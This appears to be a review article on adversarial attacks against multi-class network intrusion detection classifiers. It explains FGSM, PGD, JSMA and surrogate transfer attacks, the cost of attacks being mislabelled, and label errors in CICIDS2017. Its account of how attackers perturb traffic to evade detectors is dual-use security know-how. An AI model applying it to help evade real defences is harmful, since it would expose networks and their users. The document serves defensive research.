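# Adversarial robustness of multi-class network intrusion detection classifiers

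## Network traffic classifiers and adversarial examples

A network intrusion detection system monitors the traffic on a computer network and raises an alert when it finds signs of unauthorised activity. Many such systems now contain a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort traffic into categories. A binary classifier labels traffic as benign or malicious, while a multi-class classifier has one label for benign traffic and one for each of several types of network attack, such as a port scan (probing a machine to find out which of its services answer) or a denial-of-service flood (sending a machine so much traffic that it cannot serve its users). Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier stays correct when someone alters the traffic to cause errors. Some early work on the problem concerned spam filters, but the algorithms researchers now use most to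 attack classifiers come from image recognition.

*Micro-Signatures* (Harang and Mell) divides intrusion detection into signature detection and anomaly detection. Signature detection compares traffic with patterns written for particular known attacks, so a match identifies the attack. Anomaly detection models normal activity and flags departures from it. It can catch previously unrecorded attacks, but an alert shows only that something is unusual. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) adds that signatures produce few false alarms but go out of date quickly, while anomaly detectors need less updating but produce more false alarms.

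A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have already labelled, so it can identify only the attack types in its training labels. Given a new kind of attack, an ordinary multi-class classifier still returns one of its existing labels, and a binary classifier does not identify the type.

### From packets to an alert

Suppose somebody scans a server, and one of the probes is a packet asking to open a connection on port 22, where a remote-login service usually listens. The server sends back a packet refusing the connection, and the exchange is over in 0.4 milliseconds. A sensor on the network copies both packets.

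Software then groups packets into flows. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Parlanti and Catania, 2025) defines a flow as a set of packets that share certain attributes within a time interval. These attributes are usually the source and destination addresses and ports, and the protocol. The flow record summarises the conversation but leaves out its content. Monitoring devices can send these records in a common format, IPFIX, which is specified in *RFC 7011* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013).

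Every number in a flow record depends on how the software sets the flow's boundaries. *ISCXFlowMeter*, a tool that turns captured traffic into flow records, treats the direction of the first packet as forward and computes timing statistics separately for each direction. A flow over TCP, the protocol behind most web and login traffic, usually ends when one side closes the connection. UDP, a simpler protocol, has no closing step, so its flows end after a timeout that the user sets, for instance 600 seconds.

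The probe's record might show a duration of 0.0004 seconds and one packet in each direction, neither with any content. A fuller record has dozens of such features, including average packet sizes and times between packets. Together they form a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Because durations and byte counts have very different ranges, the software usually rescales each feature, often by subtracting its minimum in the training data and dividing by its range, so that values run from 0 to 1.

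The classifier turns this vector into one score per class. For example, a neural network with three classes might give raw scores of 1.0 for benign, 3.0 for port scan and 0.5 for flood. The softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, converts the raw scores $z$ into positive numbers that add up to one, in this case 0.11, 0.82 and 0.07. The system picks the class with the highest score, so it raises a "port scan" alert here and would raise no alert if benign had scored highest.

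A single refused connection is weak evidence of a scan. Parlanti and Catania point out that a classifier working on one flow at a time has no information about the sequence, and a scan may be detectable only as a series of connections to ports 22, 23, 21, 80 and 443. Some systems model sequences, but much of the research on adversarial attacks concerns classifiers of single flows.

Three families of classifier recur in that research. One is the neural network, which passes the features through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the correct label. Because the computation is differentiable, anyone who has the network can calculate how a small change in each input feature would change the loss.

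A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random subset of the data or features. Each tree classifies a flow through a series of threshold tests, such as whether the flow lasted less than two seconds.

Boosted trees are trained in sequence, with each new tree correcting the errors of the trees before it. LightGBM is a widely used implementation. The output of a tree-based model changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The standard attacks on neural networks rely on gradients and therefore fail against trees unless the attacker finds a way to work around this.

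### The public datasets

Few researchers can share real corporate traffic, so most studies use a handful of public datasets. The class counts below follow common usage and include benign traffic as a class.

- NSL-KDD (2009): a cleaned-up version of a 1999 competition dataset, with five classes.
- UNSW-NB15 (2015): traffic from a laboratory network in Australia, with ten classes.
- CICIDS2017 (2017): five days of simulated office traffic, with 15 classes.
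- Bot-IoT (2018): simulated traffic of internet-connected devices and botnets, with five classes.
- IoT-23 (2020): 23 captures from such devices, most of them infected, with a class count that depends on how a study merges the detailed labels.
- ACI-IoT-2023 (2023): traffic from a US Army Cyber Institute testbed of connected devices, with 12 classes.

Class sizes in these collections are very uneven, and researchers have found errors in some of them, CICIDS2017 included.

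### Counting errors class by class

A confusion matrix shows which classes a classifier mixes up. Each row covers the flows that belong to one class, and each column covers the flows to which the classifier gave one label. This invented example has 1,000 flows and no adversary.

| True class | Labelled benign | Labelled flood | Labelled port scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 880 | 8 | 12 | 900 |
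| Flood | 6 | 72 | 2 | 80 |
| Port scan | 4 | 10 | 6 | 20 |

Precision is the share of flows with a given label that deserve it. Recall is the share of a class's flows that receive its label. For floods, precision is 72 out of 90, or 0.80, and recall is 72 out of 80, or 0.90. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.90}{0.80 + 0.90} \approx 0.85.$$

By the same calculation, F1 is 0.98 for benign traffic and 0.30 for port scans, because the classifier labels only 6 of the 20 scans correctly and only 6 of its 20 "port scan" labels are right.

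Macro-averaged F1 is the plain average over classes, (0.98 + 0.85 + 0.30) / 3, or 0.71. Overall accuracy, the share of all flows labeled correctly, is 0.958. Averaging F1 by class size gives about 0.96, because the 900 easy benign flows far outweigh the 20 hard scans. Reporting only accuracy or weighted F1 can therefore hide both a class that the model has barely learned and the damage an adversary does to that class.

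The off-diagonal cells in the two malicious rows show two kinds of error. The classifier labeled ten malicious flows as benign, which is evasion and produces no alert. It labeled another twelve as the wrong attack, which is cross-attack confusion. This does produce an alert, but whoever reads it may take the wrong countermeasure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "evasion attack" more broadly, for any change to an input that alters a trained model's prediction, whichever label results.

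### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, carry the definition over from images. Let $f$ be a classifier that maps a feature vector $x$ to one of $K$ labels. An adversarial example is a changed vector $x' = x + \delta$ such that

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon.$$

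$\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Most work on flows measures $\delta$ by the maximum norm ($p = \infty$), which is the largest change to any one feature, so the attacker may change every feature as long as none changes by more than $\epsilon$. The definition compares the new label with the old one, but robust accuracy compares the new label with the true one, so the classifier in the table, which mislabels 4.2% of unperturbed flows, has a robust accuracy of 0.958 at $\epsilon = 0$.

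A small perturbation budget is meant to keep changes to an image too slight for a person to notice, but it can allow large changes to a network flow. If the longest flow in the training data lasts 120 seconds, a budget of 0.1 on the rescaled duration allows a change of 12 seconds, which would make a 0.4-millisecond probe about 30,000 times longer. A change within the budget may also describe traffic that no working attack could produce.

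*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that a linear model is enough to explain why small changes to the input matter. Let $w \cdot x$ be the benign score minus the port-scan score. Changing $x$ by $\delta$ shifts this difference by $w \cdot \delta$. If each feature can change by at most $\epsilon$, the largest increase comes from moving every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. With $n$ features and an average absolute weight of $m$, these small changes add up to a shift of $\epsilon m n$. For 80 features, an average absolute weight of 0.5 and a limit of 0.1 per feature, the shift is 4, more than enough to reverse the two-point deficit in the port-scan example.

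Under the same assumptions, a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit would give a shift of 39. Flow records have fewer features, so an attacker's small changes to each one add up to a smaller shift. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that having several classes complicates the attack, because a single perturbation usually doesn't align with the weights of every class.

In their experiments, a logistic regression (a linear two-class model) told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after perturbation with a budget of 0.25. That is a large change for pixel values between 0 and 1, though they argued that people can still read the digits.

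### What the attacker knows and wants

NIST (2025) sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. They may know the architecture but not the weights, or have similar training data and know which features the system uses.

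Few outsiders will ever have white-box access to a company's intrusion detector, but researchers test with it because it shows the worst case. Querying the detector is also difficult. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) describes an attacker who alters a few features at each attempt and treats an acknowledgement as a sign of success and silence as a sign of failure. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini warn that frequent probing of this kind can itself set off alerts.

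An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen wrong label, which for a malicious flow is usually "benign". With only two labels, these goals are the same for malicious flows because "benign" is the only wrong label available, so every successful untargeted attack evades detection. With three or more labels, an untargeted attack can succeed without evading detection. For example, lowering a probe's port-scan score may leave "flood" as the top label, which counts as a success for the attacker in an untargeted test even though the flow still triggers an alert.

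Attacks on flow classifiers can aim for any wrong label or for a specific one. Alatwi and Morisset describe an experiment in which Abusnaina and colleagues attacked a neural network with full knowledge of it. Generic image-style methods made the network mislabel 99.84% of flows. The team's own method, FlowMerge, blended each flow's features with those of a flow from a chosen class, and the network assigned the result to that class every time.

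### FGSM, PGD and JSMA

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, takes one step. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$ with correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows how the loss responds to each feature, and FGSM keeps only its signs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out the two versions side by side:

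$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)) \quad \text{(untargeted)}$$

$$x' = x - \epsilon\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)) \quad \text{(targeted at label } t\text{)}$$

The untargeted version increases the loss for the correct label, and the targeted version decreases the loss for $t$. With two labels, they produce exactly the same flow. If $p$ is the model's probability for "malicious", the usual loss is $-\log p$ for a malicious label and $-\log(1-p)$ for a benign one. Any change that raises one loss lowers the other, so their gradients point in opposite directions, and the minus sign in the targeted formula cancels the difference. With three or more labels, this cancellation generally fails.

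*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the best possible perturbation. The gradient at the original input may poorly predict how the loss changes a full $\epsilon$ away, so withstanding FGSM is only weak evidence that a classifier is robust.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of their work on robustness:

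$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $t$ counts steps, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi$ is a projection that moves any point outside the allowed region back to its edge. Under the maximum norm, the projection clips each feature to its allowed range. Suppose a rescaled feature starts at 0.30, the budget is 0.10 and the step size is 0.04. If the gradient stays positive, the feature goes to 0.34, 0.38 and then 0.42, which the projection clips to 0.40. FGSM would have reached 0.40 in one step. If the gradient changes sign along the way, PGD reverses direction, but FGSM cannot because it takes only one step.

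PGD usually starts from random points inside the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from image networks and does not prove the conjecture, but PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

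The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) tries to change few input features. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) compute the Jacobian, a table of how each class's output responds to each input feature. They use it to build a saliency map, which ranks features by how well changing them would raise the target class's output and lower the other classes' outputs. The algorithm changes the top-ranked features, recomputes the map, and repeats until the predicted label flips or it reaches a limit on the number of changes.

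On handwritten digits, JSMA produced the chosen wrong label 97.1% of the time while altering an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. However, each altered pixel may change a lot, so JSMA attacks are not comparable in size to PGD attacks at a given $\epsilon$. JSMA is appealing for network traffic because an attacker may control only a few features of a flow.

### Transfer from a surrogate model

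All three methods require access to the internals of a differentiable model. An outside attacker lacks this access, and a random forest is not differentiable. In either case, the attacker can train a surrogate model to stand in for the target. The attacker collects traffic similar to the target's training data, or sends inputs to the target and records the labels it returns, then trains a neural network or other differentiable model on this data. The attacker then runs FGSM or PGD against the surrogate and tries the resulting inputs on the target.

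An adversarial example made on one model works on another to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured this on handwritten digits across five kinds of model. A decision tree mislabelled 87% of the examples made on a logistic regression. Depending on the source model, the tree's error ranged from 47% to 89%, against 1% to 38% for a neural network. The tree's lack of a usable gradient therefore gave it little protection. Voting did not help much either, as an ensemble of all five models still mislabelled up to 44% of the examples. They also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google through surrogates built from 800 queries, and drove their error rates to 96% and 89% respectively.

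These rates count any wrong digit, so they don't measure how often the target model gives the same wrong label as the surrogate. This matters for a multi-class intrusion detector because an attack misclassified as benign raises no alert, while one misclassified as a different attack still raises an alert, but with the wrong name.

Transfer rates measured on images of digits are not a safe guide to rates on network flows. Even among image classifiers, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the share of adversarial examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini write that transfer frequently fails on network traffic, where feature distributions differ between settings and features depend on one another.

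The success of a transfer attack also depends heavily on how closely the surrogate's training data match the target's. An experimenter who trains the two models on separate halves of CICIDS2017, with the same features, gives the attacker a lot of information about the target. This is a grey-box attack by NIST's definitions, though many papers would call it black-box. Its success rate is weak evidence of how well an attacker who has never seen the target's network would do.

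## Why intrusion detectors name the type of attack

A wrong attack name can do harm because security teams use the name to decide how quickly to act and what to do first. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises organisations to sort incidents by type, such as data breach, ransomware, account takeover or denial of service, and then to prioritise them by scope, likely impact and urgency. It also suggests writing procedures for the most common types. Many organisations keep these as playbooks, which list the steps staff should take in a given situation.

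NIST notes that suspicious events are generally too numerous for people to review, so software has to filter them first. NIST also suggests automatically opening and assigning tickets for certain types of alert. In an organisation that follows this advice, the classifier's label may determine who reads an alert and how soon.

The attack type also roughly indicates how far an intrusion has progressed, one of the factors NIST lists for ranking incidents. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, groups them by purpose, from reconnaissance to impact. A port scan is reconnaissance, password guessing is an attempt to obtain credentials, and a traffic flood is already doing damage. Parlanti and Catania found that the common public datasets lean towards the late stages, so a classifier trained on them may have few labels for the early activity that a team would most like to catch.

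Husák, Manoj and Kumar (2024), in *Machine Learning in Intrusion Detection*, argue that the type of attack affects which facts belong in the alert. For a scan that tries one port across many machines, the team needs the scanner's address and the port number, while the list of scanned machines is long and of little use. For a distributed flood, the target's address and port are useful, but there may be a vast number of sources. They consider an alert that reports only "attack" no more informative than one from an anomaly detector, and they regard attack names as a strong advantage that signature-based systems still have over machine learning.

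### Responding to a flood, a scan and password guessing

Playbooks differ between organisations, but the first steps for these three attacks have little in common.

| Attack | Useful details | Typical first steps |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | Address and port under attack | Ask the internet provider to filter the traffic; keep the service running |
| Port scan | Scanner's address and the ports it tried | Block or watch the source; close services that should not be reachable |
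| Password guessing | Accounts tried, and whether any login succeeded | Lock accounts or change passwords; check what happened after any successful login |

If a classifier labels password guessing against a remote-login server as a flood, the team may spend its first half hour checking the server's load and calling the provider while the accounts stay open. If one of the guesses has already worked, the attacker can use that time to reach other machines. The alert may also lack the account names, which are the most useful facts, because they are in the server's logs and not in the flow records.

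Labelling a flood as a port scan could delay the response. Scans of public addresses are constant and most lead to nothing, so a team may rank them low and leave the alert in a queue until users complain that the service is down. Labelling a scan as a flood may do much less harm, only sending someone to check a server that is running normally.

Attack names remain useful after the immediate response. Investigators have to reconstruct the order of events and find the root cause, and a port-scan alert from the week before a break-in may show how the attacker found the server. NIST also advises organisations to notify affected customers, regulators and law enforcement where the rules require it, and describes the benefits of sharing attackers' methods with others in the same sector. Wrong names in stored alerts would distort the timeline and any statistics used in later security planning. Investigators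 can correct them if they still have the original traffic or server logs.

This case for naming attacks rests mostly on reasoning, with few measurements to support it. Husák and colleagues consulted experts from industry and academia, but they describe their paper as preparation for a fuller survey or formal interviews. Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider (2023) ran a user study with security practitioners in *SoK*, but they used it to check their claims about evaluation, chiefly that published research gives little basis for estimating a detector's value in practice.

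### Three designs

The simplest design is a single two-label model, which leaves an analyst or another tool to work out the type of attack.

A single multi-class model detects an attack and names its type in one step. However, it can miss a malicious flow when the score is split between several attack types. Suppose the softmax scores are 0.40 for benign, 0.35 for flood and 0.25 for port scan. The two attack scores add up to 0.60, but benign has the highest single score, so the system raises no alert. Adding up the attack scores before comparing them with the benign score would avoid this error.

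In a two-stage system, a two-label model flags suspicious flows, and a second model, trained only on attacks, identifies the type of attack in each flagged flow. Macko, Pištek and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of a Supervised Classification Filter*, suggest such a cascade to name attacks while keeping the detection performance of a two-label model. This works because the second model doesn't affect which flows raise an alert.

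The second model cannot correct the first one's mistakes. A flow that the first model labels benign never reaches the second, and a benign flow that it flags by mistake will receive an attack name because the second model has no benign label. The error rates also combine. If the first model catches 97% of attacks and the second names 90% of those correctly, about 87% of attacks end up with the right name.

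Husák and colleagues propose training a separate model for each type of attack, all using the same sample of benign traffic. A team could then retrain or switch off one poor detector without changing the others, though running so many models may slow the system severely. The researchers also consider giving a single flow several attack labels, which would suit intrusions that fit more than one category but would require much more elaborate training data.

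Some two-stage systems do not name the type of attack. Macko and colleagues built one in which a two-label classifier catches familiar attacks and an anomaly detector then checks everything the classifier passed as benign. When they left botnet traffic out of the classifier's training, the classifier alone detected none of it and the combined system detected 65%. But with every attack type back in training, the combined system raised about 342,000 false alarms on the test traffic, compared with about 4,900 for the classifier alone.

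### The price of more labels on unperturbed traffic

Macko and colleagues also compared a two-label model with a many-label one. They used UGR'16, a dataset of real traffic from an internet provider with some synthetic attacks added. They summarised the flows from each source address over three-minute windows and trained a random forest of each kind. Before scoring the many-label model, they merged all its attack types into one "attack" label. This practice, called collapsed scoring, ignores confusion between attack types, so any remaining difference between the models is in how well they detect attacks.

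| | Two labels | Many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Attack windows detected, out of 1,918 | 1,859 (96.9%) | 1,760 (91.8%) |
| False alarms | 4,948 | 14,388 |
| Share of alerts that were real attacks | 27% | 11% |

The extra labels may not explain all of this gap, because the two training sets differed. Background traffic made up half of the two-label model's examples but only one in seven of the many-label model's, and a model trained on relatively little background traffic is more likely to raise false alarms. This difference does not easily explain the missed attacks, though, since training on a larger share of attacks should, if anything, make a model more likely to flag them. Macko and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on other data in which two-label models performed better.

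*Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop on data from industrial control systems, the computers that run physical plant. The SWaT and WADI datasets come from testbeds for water treatment and water distribution, and HAI is another public benchmark. All three consist of sensor and actuator readings, not network flows. A random forest's macro-averaged F1, in per cent, fell on each dataset.

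| Dataset | Two labels | Several labels |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 85.44 | 37.84 |
| WADI | 85.21 | 42.92 |
| HAI | 76.67 | 58.01 |

Kampourakis and colleagues labelled attacks by how the readings behaved rather than by attack type, because the datasets record only whether an attack was under way. They cut the readings into windows of 60 samples and used a formula to label each attack window by its most pronounced behaviour (drift, spike, oscillation, repetition or switching), even where a window contained several. They warn that the comparison with two-label classification changes the task, the metric and the labels at the same time, and that the drop in score is not evidence that two-label scores hide failures of detection.

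The change in scoring alone can produce a large difference. In the invented example of 1,000 flows, macro-averaged F1 over the three classes was 0.71. Merging flood and port scan into one malicious class raises it to 0.92 without changing any predictions, because confusion between the two attacks no longer counts as an error and the badly learned port-scan class no longer makes up a third of the average. The fall from 85.44% to 37.84% on SWaT is therefore poor evidence of how many attacks a many-label system would miss.

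### How much a wrong name matters

One side of the dispute holds that only evasion matters, because any alert reaches an analyst who can find out what is happening. NIST's guidance partly supports this view. The team first checks that an incident has occurred and only then reviews it in more detail to determine its type, so the classifier's label is at most a first guess. Kampourakis and colleagues go further and describe the response to an intrusion in traditional IT as largely uniform. They contrast this with industrial plants, where a sudden spike may call for an immediate safety shutdown, while a slow drift may call for recalibration over several hours.

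"Largely uniform" seems too strong. Locking an account does nothing against a flooding attack, and NIST itself suggests that the criteria for choosing containment measures could include the type of incident.

Others argue that a wrong name can delay or misdirect the response. The argument that relies on an analyst holds only if a person reads the alert before any action is taken, which is not always the case. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that some intrusion detection systems include automated mitigation. NIST asks organisations to consider automating some containment measures and authorising their internet providers to act automatically against large distributed floods.

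With such automation, a wrong name can trigger the wrong action. Husák and colleagues warn that an incorrect response can harm the infrastructure, restrict legitimate users and damage the security team's reputation. They write that operators therefore often set detection thresholds high enough to eliminate false alarms, even if this means missing attacks. They are mainly concerned with benign traffic flagged as malicious, but filtering a server's traffic because of a misnamed scan could do similar damage.

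An attacker might also exploit how a team ranks its alerts. If the team reviews port scans last, an attacker who disguises password guessing as a scan may have almost as much time before anyone investigates as one who disguises it as benign traffic.

In *Defending against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks using Hierarchical Learning*, McCarthy, Ghadafi and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that an attacker could plausibly gain from confusion between malicious classes, but they consider confusion between subtypes less serious than evasion. For example, they consider it worse for a classifier to label a denial-of-service attack benign than to confuse Hulk with Slowhttptest, two tools for overloading web servers.

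The ranking is convincing for Hulk and Slowhttptest, since with either name the team would check the right server for the right general problem. The remedies still differ somewhat. Hulk sends a mass of requests, while Slowhttptest ties up connections by sending data very slowly, so a limit on the request rate may stop Hulk but have no effect on Slowhttptest. The example also leaves open how to rank password guessing labelled as a flood, which is a different problem altogether, although McCarthy and colleagues regard errors between broad classes as more severe than errors within one.

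The disagreement comes down to the cost of a wrong name. Let $E$ be the number of malicious flows labelled benign, $M$ the number labelled as the wrong attack, and $c$ the cost of a wrong name relative to that of a missed attack. The total cost, counted in missed attacks, is

$$E + cM.$$

Collapsed scoring uses $c = 0$, which is appropriate for anyone who cares only about evasion. Robust accuracy counts every wrong label equally, so it uses $c = 1$ for malicious flows.

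The choice of $c$ can reverse a comparison between two classifiers. The classifier in the 1,000-flow example has $E = 10$ and $M = 12$. Suppose a second classifier has $E = 5$ and $M = 30$ on the same flows. Measured by $E + cM$, the second classifier is better at $c = 0$ (5 against 10) and worse at $c = 1$ (35 against 22). The two are equal at $c = 5/18$, or about 0.28.

Neither McCarthy and colleagues nor Husák and colleagues measured $c$, and no single value would suit every pair of attacks. $c$ should be close to zero when a person checks each alert and the two attacks call for similar responses. It could exceed 1 if the wrong name triggers an automatic action that itself does damage while the real attack continues.

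## How training data and labels define the attack classes

A flow's "correct" class is its label in the dataset. A dataset's creators choose the class names, and a program assigns them to flows by a fixed rule. If the rule is faulty, or if two classes cover nearly the same traffic, the problem affects every score computed from the labels, including robust accuracy. CICIDS2017 is the clearest example because researchers have checked it closely.

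### The original labels of CICIDS2017

Researchers produced the CICIDS2017 traffic in July 2017 by attacking a network on a schedule while software imitated the everyday activity of 25 users. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* lists the attack times. For example, password guessing against a file-transfer service ran from 9:20 to 10:20 on Tuesday, and SQL injection ran for two minutes on Thursday morning. Most of the attacks came from a single machine.

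The labelling rule used only this timetable and the machines' addresses. Any flow between attacker and victim during an attack's time window received that attack's name, which produced 14 attack labels plus benign. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, 2021) later rebuilt the dataset from the captured packets. The table gives their flow counts before and after correction.

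| Label | Attack | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-Patator | Password guessing, file transfer | 7,934 | 3,973 |
| SSH-Patator | Password guessing, remote login | 5,898 | 2,980 |
| DoS Hulk | Mass of web requests | 230,124 | 158,469 |
| DoS GoldenEye | Mass of web requests | 10,293 | 7,567 |
| DoS Slowhttptest | Very slow web requests | 5,499 | 1,742 |
| DoS slowloris | Very slow web requests | 5,791 | 4,001 |
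| Heartbleed | Reading a server's memory through a software flaw | 11 | 11 |
| Web brute force | Password guessing on a web page | 1,507 | 151 |
| Web XSS | Planting a script in a web page | 652 | 27 |
| Web SQL injection | Sending database commands through a web form | 21 | 12 |
| Infiltration | Taking over a machine inside the network | 36 | 32 |
| Bot | Remote control of infected machines | 1,956 | 738 |
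| PortScan | Probing for open services | 158,842 | 159,023 |
| DDoS | Flood from several machines | 128,022 | 95,123 |

The CICIDS2017 labels differ in how finely they divide the traffic. Four of them name tools for overloading a web server, while "Infiltration" covers a sequence of steps that began with a malicious download. A researcher could reasonably merge the four tool labels into one class or keep them separate. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that published experiments on CICIDS2017 use different class distributions and some leave out classes. Robust accuracies reported on CICIDS2017 may therefore come from different classification problems.

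### Broken flows and failed attacks

Many of the errors came from CICFlowMeter, the program that turned packets into flow records. It ended a TCP flow at the first FIN packet, although that packet means only that one side has finished sending. The closing packets that followed became a second flow, usually two packets long, with the same label as the first. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset. Some also caused the program to record later flows in the wrong direction. The labelling rule depended on direction, so some attack flows were labelled benign.

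The labelling rule was also faulty because it gave an attack name to every flow in the time window, including connections that failed or carried no data. The infected machines' controller refused two in three of their connections, but the refused connections still had the label "Bot". Engelen and colleagues added "Attempted" to the label of attack flows in which the attacker sent no data, as in "Bot - Attempted". They exempted port scans, which can work without sending data. By their counts, the relabelling changed about 9,100 flows, including 652 of the 679 XSS flows that remained after the first repairs.

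Engelen and colleagues could not repair the Hulk attack. Its traffic came from an outdated version of the Hulk tool, which sent requests to close each connection instead of keeping it open. A classifier trained on Hulk, the largest attack class in the original data, therefore learns to recognise a flood that Engelen and colleagues consider ineffective.

To measure the effect of the repairs, they trained a random forest on each version and counted "Attempted" flows as benign. The weighted average F1 was 0.99 both times, but F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.99 for bot traffic and from 0.18 to 0.79 for XSS. On the original data, the forest had learned to recognise bot traffic by its RST packets, which abort a connection, so it was detecting refused connections. A model like that might keep its "Bot" label however much an attacker changed the timing of the traffic, and would then appear robust only because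 it relied on RST packets.

McCarthy and colleagues kept the "Attempted" flows as separate classes. Ten of the 14 attack types have them, making 25 classes in total. On unperturbed traffic, their neural network had an F1 of 0.99 for Hulk and 0.97 for GoldenEye, but only 0.58 for "Hulk - Attempted" and 0.63 for "GoldenEye - Attempted". The network probably confused the two "Attempted" classes with each other, because both tools attacked the same web server from the same machine and a connection that carries no request holds little evidence of which tool opened it. Its lowest F1, 0.11, was for slowloris, and the published class counts suggest that it labelled most slowloris flows as bot traffic.

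The extra labels also affect the robustness figures. McCarthy and colleagues perturbed malicious flows to make them look benign and reported success on about 90% of them. In their per-class counts, the network kept the correct label for 194 of 902 "Attempted" flows, which come from failed attacks, but for only 7 of 1,246 flows from attacks that had succeeded. Excluding the failed attacks, which matter least to a defender, would raise the success rate to 99.4%.

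Several repaired versions of the dataset now exist. Liu, Engelen and others released one in 2022, after the 2021 version, and *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) describes LYCOS-IDS2017, for which another team rewrote the flow program. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) reports that even the patched CICFlowMeter lacks a standard active timeout, the limit at which ordinary monitoring equipment splits a long-running flow. A slow attack that keeps its connections open could therefore produce quite different records on a company's own equipment.

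### Rare classes and class weights

The original CICIDS2017 files contain 11 Heartbleed flows and, by McCarthy and colleagues' count, 231,073 Hulk flows, a ratio of about 1 to 21,000. Bot-IoT is also uneven, but benign traffic is one of its rare classes. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) uses a subset of 668,522 flows: 576,884 distributed floods, 91,082 reconnaissance, 477 benign and 79 data theft. On this subset, a classifier that labeled every flow a flood would be 86% accurate, and missing every data theft flow would lower a classifier's accuracy by only about 0.01 percentage points.

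A common remedy is to make errors on rare classes count for more during training. The usual weight for class $c$ is

$$w_c = \frac{N}{C \, n_c},$$

where $N$ is the number of training flows, $C$ the number of classes and $n_c$ the number of flows in the class. In the Bot-IoT subset, the weight for theft is 668,522 / (4 × 79), or about 2,116, and the weight for floods is about 0.29. One theft flow then counts as much as 7,300 flood flows, and each class has the same total weight. Oversampling has a similar effect. It repeats the rare flows, or creates new ones by blending neighbouring examples, until the classes are closer in size.

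Neither repeating rare examples nor giving them more weight adds information about how an attack can vary. All 11 Heartbleed flows come from a single 20-minute run against one machine, so a classifier trained on them thousands of times still learns only about that run. Engelen and colleagues warn that a detector trained on one configuration of an attack tool may behave unpredictably on another. Weighting also magnifies labelling errors, since one flood flow wrongly labelled as theft would have as much influence as thousands of correctly labelled flows.

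Rare classes are hard to test as well as to learn. Vitorino and colleagues held back 30% of the data for testing, which leaves about 24 theft flows. Even if a model recognised all 24, its true recall could be as low as 88% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), assuming the flows are independent. Rare classes often do worst under perturbation, so the measurements are least certain where errors are most likely. The 477 benign flows are also too few for a precise false-alarm rate, which complicates comparisons between binary and multi-class models.

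### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a classifier has information about the test labels that it would not have in use. In CICIDS2017, time and address determine the label, so a classifier that receives both can reproduce the labelling rule without learning anything about attacks. Engelen and colleagues recommend removing the timestamp, both addresses, the source port and the flow identifier. They leave open whether to keep the destination port, which can provide useful information about the service under attack but can also reveal the label. For instance, the timetable lists port 444 for the Heartbleed attack, and little ordinary traffic uses that port.

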